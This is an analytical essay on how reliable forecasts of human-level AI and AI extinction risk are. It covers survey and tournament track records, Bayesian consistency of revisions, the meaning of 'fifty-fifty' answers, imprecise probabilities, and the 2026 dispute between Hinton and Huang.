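Hinton has a failed forecast of his own. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

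Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. Hinton predicted when AI would be able to do the scan reading, and from that drew a conclusion about the whole occupation. His later forecast of AI more intelligent than people avoids that mistake because it makes no claim about jobs. He was also less confident in it, giving even odds where he had earlier said "completely obvious".

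Hinton may have expected AI too soon in radiology but too late overall. In the same period as his radiology forecast, he thought machines smarter than people were decades away, a view he dropped in 2023 because he had come to expect them much sooner. These two forecasts therefore give no basis for adjusting his current estimate in either direction.

### Always twenty years away

Famous failures are a poor sample, because people remember the most embarrassing ones. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to avoid this bias by analysing 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Hinton's twenty years is in the middle of that range.

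A cynical explanation for predicting AI in twenty years is that the date is near enough to attract attention but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone checks. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the related suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, and found no support for it.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The data they had published did not record who counted as an expert. Sarma and colleagues still repeated the result in 2026 as evidence that forecasts of AGI have a poor record. In its own comparison, AI Impacts found that people working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI much sooner than other AI researchers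 did.

Grace's correction concerned the comparison between experts and others, so the cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years may well be real. But nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside that cluster, and the predictions came from public statements, which over-represent people who expect AI soon.

A forecaster can reasonably keep saying "twenty years" for decades. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is constant, the median stays twenty years ahead until the breakthrough happens. Suppose someone in 1965 gave even odds of a breakthrough within twenty years, and repeated the forecast in 1985 and 2005. If those odds were right, the chance of all three periods passing without a breakthrough was 0.5³, or one in eight. Such a run should make people suspect that the forecasts were too optimistic, but a one-in-eight result is not very surprising.

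Hundreds of forecasters making the same prediction in the same years would not make the evidence much stronger, because all their forecasts concern one event and would fail together.

### Dated milestones in the researcher surveys

Shorter-range forecasts by the same kinds of people provide more evidence, because the dates for many of them have passed. The AI Impacts surveys include dozens of milestones, such as folding laundry or winning the World Series of Poker. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that AI would translate languages better than a fluent amateur by 2024 and write a good high-school history essay by 2026. AI did the first roughly on time, and chatbots could arguably do the second by 2023.

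Grace and colleagues compared the milestone forecasts from different survey rounds but did not score them against outcomes. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and 3 had earlier ones. At first sight, researchers seem to have been too optimistic in 2016 and then corrected themselves.

The survey's method alone could produce much of this pattern. The organisers kept every 2016 task in later rounds, including any they thought AI had already achieved, and the curve they fit to each answer starts on the day of the survey. A task that the 2016 group expected by 2020 could therefore only get a later date in 2023, even if AI had accomplished it on schedule. To measure accuracy, someone would have to decide when AI first met each task's definition, which is difficult for tasks such as writing a good essay.

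Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Less than two years later, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Olympiad problems are much easier than research, but the result suggests that the researchers had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics relative to fiction.

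### The 2022 tournament

The most careful test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI. Three of the results are scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

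| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the Olympiad question is scored as a yes-or-no forecast, superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and experts get 0.84. A fifty-fifty guess would have scored 0.25. An outcome with a 2.3% chance occurs about one time in 43, so this miss alone might be bad luck. But progress was faster than expected on all four questions. The four misses are not fully independent, because one general surge in language model progress could have caused them all.

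Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Any correction for bias in the groups' AI forecasts therefore has to be based on their record on AI specifically, which is a handful of results from three years.

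The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and that both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

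The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Whether AI will surpass human intelligence is a different kind of question. Assuming no change means assuming it never will, and extending a trend requires choosing one and deciding where on it AI overtakes people.

### More recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel has also been too cautious about benchmarks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than forecast.

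The panel underestimated progress, but by less than the jump from 14% to 33% suggests. A reader pointed out beneath the article that the set contained only 15 problems. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total that AI had ever solved.

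The panel may also have been too cautious about METR's 80% time horizon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours, four fifths of the way to that forecast, with more than seven months left.

This caution matters because the same panel gives a much lower chance of AGI by 2044 than Hinton gave for his event. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Panelists who underestimate AI over the next year may well underestimate it over twenty years.

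Not every group has underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted AI developments in 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter or social media posts by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than most AI researchers did.

| Measure | Start of forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
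|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

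The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. But they covered only a year, and some people answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The revenue forecast was little more than half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the $4.7 billion starting point, which was outdated because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies also grew far faster than forecasters expected.

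The survey also included yes-or-no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during the year. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents, but they show how a well-informed group can predict test scores accurately and still do no better than chance at predicting the consequences of those scores.

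### Whether short-term skill carries over

A good record on one-year questions has not so far helped identify whose twenty-year forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant; the most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long run much as everyone else did.

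That comparison concerned risks, not the date of AGI, but the 2025 survey had a similar result. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

The reason may be that the two groups disagree more about what benchmarks mean than about how fast scores will rise. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. He can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think it brings AI only a little closer to doing every job. Eli Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, takes the same progress as a sign that AGI is near. If both would have predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a result of 40.7% gives no reason to prefer either man's timeline.

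Long-range forecasting may also require different skills. Sarma and colleagues note that someone can be well calibrated on a precise question about next year's test scores and poorly calibrated on a vague one about general intelligence. There is also no evidence on whether AI researchers' technical knowledge or superforecasters' general skill matters more for forecasting AGI. In the tournament the two groups tied overall, but experts gave two and a half times as much probability to the AI results that occurred. That is a reason to favour the experts somewhat on AI, provided that what helped them forecast benchmarks also helps them forecast AGI.

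More evidence will come in 2030, when the next group of tournament questions resolves. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, their scores will be 0.83 and 0.98. If he hasn't, both scores will be close to zero, so the result will hardly distinguish the two groups.

### Whether forecasters revise consistently

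Readers can check one aspect of a forecast before the outcome is known, because a consistent forecaster should not expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. Suppose a woman gives AI a 50% chance of surpassing people by 2044 but expects to say 70% after seeing next year's models. She already has a reason to believe the higher number and should give it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she sees an 80% chance that the coming year's news will raise her estimate to 60% and a 20% chance that it will lower it to 40%, she should say 56% today.

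The rule applies to a fixed deadline such as June 2044 but not to "within twenty years", since that period moves forward every time someone repeats the phrase.

Time alone should change the forecast a little. Under a constant yearly chance, someone who gave 50% in June 2024 had 17.5 years left by December 2026. If AI had not surpassed people by then and the forecaster had learned nothing else, the probability of its happening by June 2044 would be:

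1 − 0.5^(17.5/20) = 0.45

This small fall is consistent with the rule. In June 2024 the forecaster also gave an 8% chance that AI would surpass people within two and a half years, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The weighted average of the two possibilities, 0.08 × 100% + 0.92 × 45%, is 50% after allowing for rounding. A forecaster who used a bell curve centred on 2044 would still say 50%, because that curve gives almost no chance of it happening so soon.

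A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance and still said "fifty-fifty by 2044" at the end of 2026 would therefore have become slightly more optimistic about AI. Hinton's recent range of 3 to 10 years implies a much larger change. To move from 45% to 80%, he would need evidence that is about five times as likely if AI will surpass people by 2044 as if it will not.

Many other forecasters, including Metaculus users and Ajeya Cotra, have also shortened their timelines. The median year AI researchers give for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey round since 2016. This might suggest that forecasters are slow to accept the evidence and should already have moved further.

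That is one possible explanation, but consistent forecasters would also keep moving their dates earlier if AI really were going to arrive soon. Their probabilities would have to rise from 50% to 100% by the time it arrived, and most of their revisions would be upward. The rule prohibits only revisions that forecasters could have predicted, and in 2016 few of them could have known how quickly language models would improve.

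There have also been fewer separate revisions than it seems. About two thirds of the change in researchers' median year came in the fourteen months around the release of ChatGPT, and Metaculus users were watching the same systems. That many groups reacted to the same surprise does not show that forecasters habitually underreact. The repeated misses on benchmarks are better evidence of such a habit. The experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress, and a different panel did so again in late 2025, after three more years of rapid improvement.

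Readers cannot correct for this by extending the revisions themselves, because the results soon become absurd. Researchers' median year for HLMI moved from 2047 to 2042 in fourteen months. If it kept moving at that pace, the median would reach the current date in early 2028 and then fall in the past. Before then, either HLMI must be close or the revisions must slow down, and readers cannot tell which from the trend.

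Some forecasters have revised their estimates in both directions. Sarma and colleagues record that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 late in 2025, before the AI Futures Project's 2026 updates brought it forward again. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel again after nine months about AI's importance in 2040, 15% of participants had raised their rating by more than one level on the ten-level scale, and 11% had lowered it by more than one level. These revisions do not suggest that most panelists could have predicted the direction of their own changes.

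Hinton has not given enough comparable numbers for the same test. If he gave his probability for June 2044 once a year, others could see whether he kept revising it in the same direction, long before anyone knew whether he was right.

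## Does "fifty-fifty" state a forecast or admit ignorance?

People who say "fifty-fifty" often mean that they have no idea. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) investigated why surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, produced suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. Hinton may also have been admitting ignorance when he said "50-50" in June 2024.

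### When people answer 50%

In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found that the "blip" at 50 appears when respondents answer an open-ended question with any number, but vanishes when they use a scale that lists the possible answers. They attribute the blip to open-ended questions bringing to mind the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which some people then report as 50%. The response scale therefore affects how accurate people's stated beliefs seem.

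A few such answers can badly distort an average. Suppose a risk is really 2%. If 80 out of 100 people estimate it at 2% and the other 20 say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 11.6%, nearly six times the true risk.

In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) warned that excess 50% answers cause trouble for decision analysts, who need real probabilities, and looked at ways of redistributing them. Economists who survey people's expectations find the same cluster at 50%. *What can we learn from the fifties?* considers some of these answers "probably uninformative", so others may come from people who believe the chances are even.

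One way to find out whether people who answer 50% are making a forecast or admitting ignorance is to ask them. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and then say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. The researchers hypothesized that 50% would mean "don't know" more often than other answers did, especially among people with little education or poor number skills.

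Hinton most likely meant one half as a real probability, though not one he was sure of. He understands probability, and in his February 2024 lecture he changed his answer when the event and the period changed. He gave one half for AI overtaking people, but said "probably" for AI far surpassing them within a century. Someone who says 50% only because they have no answer has no reason to make that change. He had, however, described his 2023 forecast as one "without much confidence".

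The blip is easy to spot in a survey about breast cancer because 50% is obviously too high. It would be harder to spot in a survey about AI, where 50% is a reasonable answer. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within twenty years at 34.7% on average. If one in ten of them had answered 50% to mean "no idea", excluding those answers would lower the average only to 33%. The other respondents could not have used 50% this way, because they were given that probability and asked for the number of years.

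### Why ignorance does not justify one half

The principle of indifference holds that a person who has no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give each the same probability. AI either will or will not surpass human intelligence within twenty years, so it may seem that someone who knows nothing about the future of AI should say 50%.

The same reasoning gives 50% for "within forty years". But that chance is the sum of the chances for the first twenty years and the second twenty. If "within twenty years" also gets 50%, the chance that AI first surpasses people between years twenty and forty must be zero, and someone who knows nothing about AI cannot be certain of that.

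Dividing the future into more than two possibilities avoids the contradiction, but the answer then depends on how one divides it.

| Possibilities treated as equally likely | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| First twenty years; second twenty years; later or never | 33% | 67% |
| Each of the first four decades; later or never | 40% | 80% |
| Each of the first forty years; later or never | 49% | 98% |

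The principle of indifference works for a die because its six faces are physically alike, so there is good reason to give them equal probabilities. There is no similar reason to prefer one way of dividing the future into possibilities over another. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, treats every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely, and gives a probability of about 22% within twenty years if AI research is taken to have begun in 1956. Fifty percent can still be the right probability, but justifying it requires evidence about AI.

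An interviewer could find out what a forecaster means by "fifty-fifty within twenty years" by also asking for the probability within forty years. A forecaster who thinks the yearly chance is constant should answer 75%, and one whose forecast is a bell curve centred on year twenty should answer close to 100%. Answering "fifty-fifty" again would suggest that the first answer was an admission of ignorance.

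### A range of probabilities

A single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 500 of 1,000 throws will give heads a 50% chance on the next one. Someone who has been told that a coin is bent, but not which way, may also say 50%.

In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's probability can be a range instead of a single number. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AI surpasses human intelligence by June 2044. A person whose probability is exactly 50% should buy the ticket at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price above that. A person whose range is 30% to 70% would buy it for less than 30 cents and sell it for more than 70, but could reasonably refuse to trade at prices in between.

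Hinton could therefore have said in 2024 that the chance was somewhere between 30% and 70%. If the yearly chance is constant, the range for forty years is 51% to 91%. Giving a range like this avoids the conflict that the principle of indifference runs into, because every probability in the range rises as the deadline moves later. He could also have revised the range as he learned more. Evidence that is three times as likely if AI will surpass people by the deadline than if it won't would raise the range from 30–70% to about 56–88%.

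A range of 0% to 100% would express complete ignorance, but no evidence could ever narrow it, because Bayes' theorem never changes a probability of 0% or 100%. A useful range has to exclude some values, and choosing its limits also takes judgement. Hinton would have found a limit of 30% rather than 25% no easier to defend than an estimate of 50% rather than 45%.

Ranges can also leave a decision open. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the probability exceeds 10%, anyone whose range is 30% to 70% should take it. If it is worth taking only above 50%, part of that range supports it and part does not, so the decision-maker needs another rule, such as preparing for the worst case. People who prefer single numbers regard this as a serious drawback, though a single number settles the decision only because it leaves out the forecaster's doubt about the probability.

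Hinton's "5 to 20 years" is a range of dates, which does not by itself give the probability of any of them. He has come closer to giving an imprecise probability by putting the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%.

### The dispute over the extinction figure

That figure, which is about extinction and not about when AI will become more intelligent than people, led to a public argument in the autumn of 2026. On September 23, the podcast host Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang about it. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science. It's not grounded on research," Huang replied, according to Scribner's (2026) Axios report, *Enough predictions*. He added that the figure was not scientific just because a scientist had given it.

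Scribner describes Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. Freedom Bunker and Ajker Patrika, a Bangladeshi newspaper, describe it as the chance of human extinction. Extinction would also end society, but a society can collapse and leave survivors, so anyone who accepts the figure for extinction should think collapse is at least as likely.

Huang also called the predictions "hurtful" and suggested that they might scare young people out of going to college. This objection is about the effects of publishing the number, so it would apply even if the number were right.

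Hinton largely agrees with him about where the number came from. In August he told CNN that estimates like his were a "wild guess", because there was too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities. When the BBC asked him in September about extinction within a decade, he said that 10% was not unreasonable, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He seems surer that very low estimates are wrong than that any particular higher one is right, and expressing that requires a range rather than a single number.

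Hinton's figures are also hard to combine. According to Ajker Patrika, the 10% to 20% covers the coming decades. If each decade carried a 10% risk, the total over three decades would be 27%. He may expect most of the danger to come in the first decade, but since he calls such estimates guesses, he probably did not work them out together.

He answered Huang's criticism in a Guardian interview in October, saying that he was trying to convey "a really serious possibility" and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," he said, in a passage that Common Dreams quoted. In Ajker Patrika's Bengali version, he adds that the risk is certainly serious, though people may not know exactly how serious.

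The comparison works well for a bus because the exact probability hardly matters. Most people would also stay off a bus with a 1% chance of crashing, so the estimate could be ten times too high without changing the decision. But a passenger can easily wait for the next bus, while slowing AI might delay medical treatments and economic growth. The more harm a precaution does, the more it matters whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

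A few days before he spoke to Klein, Huang said of 2030, "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world," in an interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He cited no research for this number either. Taken literally, it is a much bolder claim than Hinton's, since no evidence could change the mind of someone who held it. He probably meant that the chance was too small to worry about.

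The two men's numbers also cover different periods. If a 10% risk over the ten years from September 2026 were spread evenly, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. The two men would then be a few percentage points apart for that period, though they may disagree much more over several decades.

Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN Huang's confidence was misplaced because nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed. This is a good objection to a confident 0%, but it also weakens Hinton's own claim that 1% would be very foolish. If nobody can calculate the risk, it is hard to see what rules out 1%.

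### Christiano's coin flip

In his November lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like" a coin flip if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He thought government action could lower the risk but would still leave it very high. This account comes from Myle's article *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, on the news aggregator NewsBreak. Myle quotes only "something like" here and paraphrases the rest, so Christiano's wording may have been stronger or weaker.

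Christiano presented his estimates as subjective judgements. He said there was no historical reference class (a set of similar past cases from which to work out a frequency) and no model that could give a settled range.

Christiano seems to have had a rough probability in mind when he said "something like" a coin flip, perhaps anywhere from a third to two thirds, though he gave no limits. The phrase could easily be another way of saying "I don't know", but his estimate changed with the question. He called the risk within six to twelve months "meaningful" instead of giving it even odds, and he thought it would be lower if governments acted.

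Christiano's 50% chance of an AI takeover assumes the fastest development, so anyone who repeats it without that condition overstates the risk. Suppose someone accepts his figure, gives that pace a 40% chance and puts the risk at 20% otherwise. The overall chance of a takeover is then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20%, or 32%. Like Hinton's 10% to 20%, this is an estimate of the chance of disaster, not a forecast of when AI will surpass people.

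### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Two years before Huang's interview, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful version of his objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government that restricts what people may do should give them reasons that others can examine. A probability can come from past cases, a tested theory or someone's judgement. Astronomers who estimate the chance of an asteroid striking the Earth have old craters to count and a theory of how asteroids move. For extinction caused by AI there are no past cases and no such theory, so a probability can only come from judgement, and writing it as a percentage makes it look like a measurement.

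Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's good record on ordinary events is weak evidence of skill at estimating rare catastrophes. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that the alternative, vague language, hides disagreement. Sherman Kent led the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s, and his analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. They had all agreed to the phrase, but when Kent asked what odds they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Hinton used almost the same phrase to explain his extinction figure. Without the figure, his listeners could have disagreed just as widely about what he meant.

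Kent went on to criticise analysts for being reluctant to be explicit. Fischhoff writes in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that most analysts are still reluctant. Climate scientists have also resisted giving numbers, although readers have sometimes taken their vague forecasts to be more confident than they intended. Fischhoff argues that nobody can tell whether to trust experts' confidence unless the experts state it explicitly and others compare it with what happens.

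He describes an October 2005 survey that did this for bird flu. It asked public health and technology experts for the probability that the H5N1 virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter, able to pass through at least two generations of human infection, within three years. The virus had not done so by October 2008, so the experts' numbers could be compared with an outcome, which would have been impossible if they had only called the danger "serious".

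This reply is strong for events that resolve within a few years. It is weaker for extinction, since nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. Two people can still compare their probabilities to see how far they disagree, but not to find out which of them is the better judge.

A second reply is that decisions require some weighing of probabilities, whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if the disaster's probability is above 5%, because 5% × one tenth × $10 trillion is $50 billion. An official who rejects it as too expensive is in effect assuming a probability below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly answer that a hidden guess is no more reliable than a published one, but other people can challenge a guess once it is published.

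Sarma and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. They also note that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help officials judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. Their approach needs less precise probabilities than the safety-rule calculation, but it still needs rough ones, because planners cannot prepare for every scenario and must choose those that are plausible enough.

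Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies much more strongly to forecasts of extinction than to timelines. Forecasters who estimate when AI will surpass people can use measured trends in computing power and task length, and can compare earlier forecasts of AI milestones with what happened. They still have to judge what level of ability would count, so their probabilities are partly subjective, but those probabilities depend less on how a survey phrases its questions. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, changing the form of the question doubled the typical forecast wait for HLMI. In Karger and colleagues' study of educated members of the public, a different format changed the estimated probability of extinction from AI by a factor of nearly a million.

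Hinton's bus comparison, by contrast, applies only to extinction, because it depends on an outcome so bad that even a small chance of it justifies precautions. AI surpassing human intelligence might be disastrous, harmless or very good, so people cannot decide what to do just from knowing that there is a "serious" chance of it by 2044.

An estimate of the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI depends partly on when such AI arrives. Suppose someone puts the chance that it arrives within twenty years at 30% to 70%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone in that period at 1% to 50%. Multiplying these gives a chance of extinction between 0.3% and 35%. The top of that range is more than a hundred times the bottom, although the highest estimate for arrival is only a little over twice the lowest.
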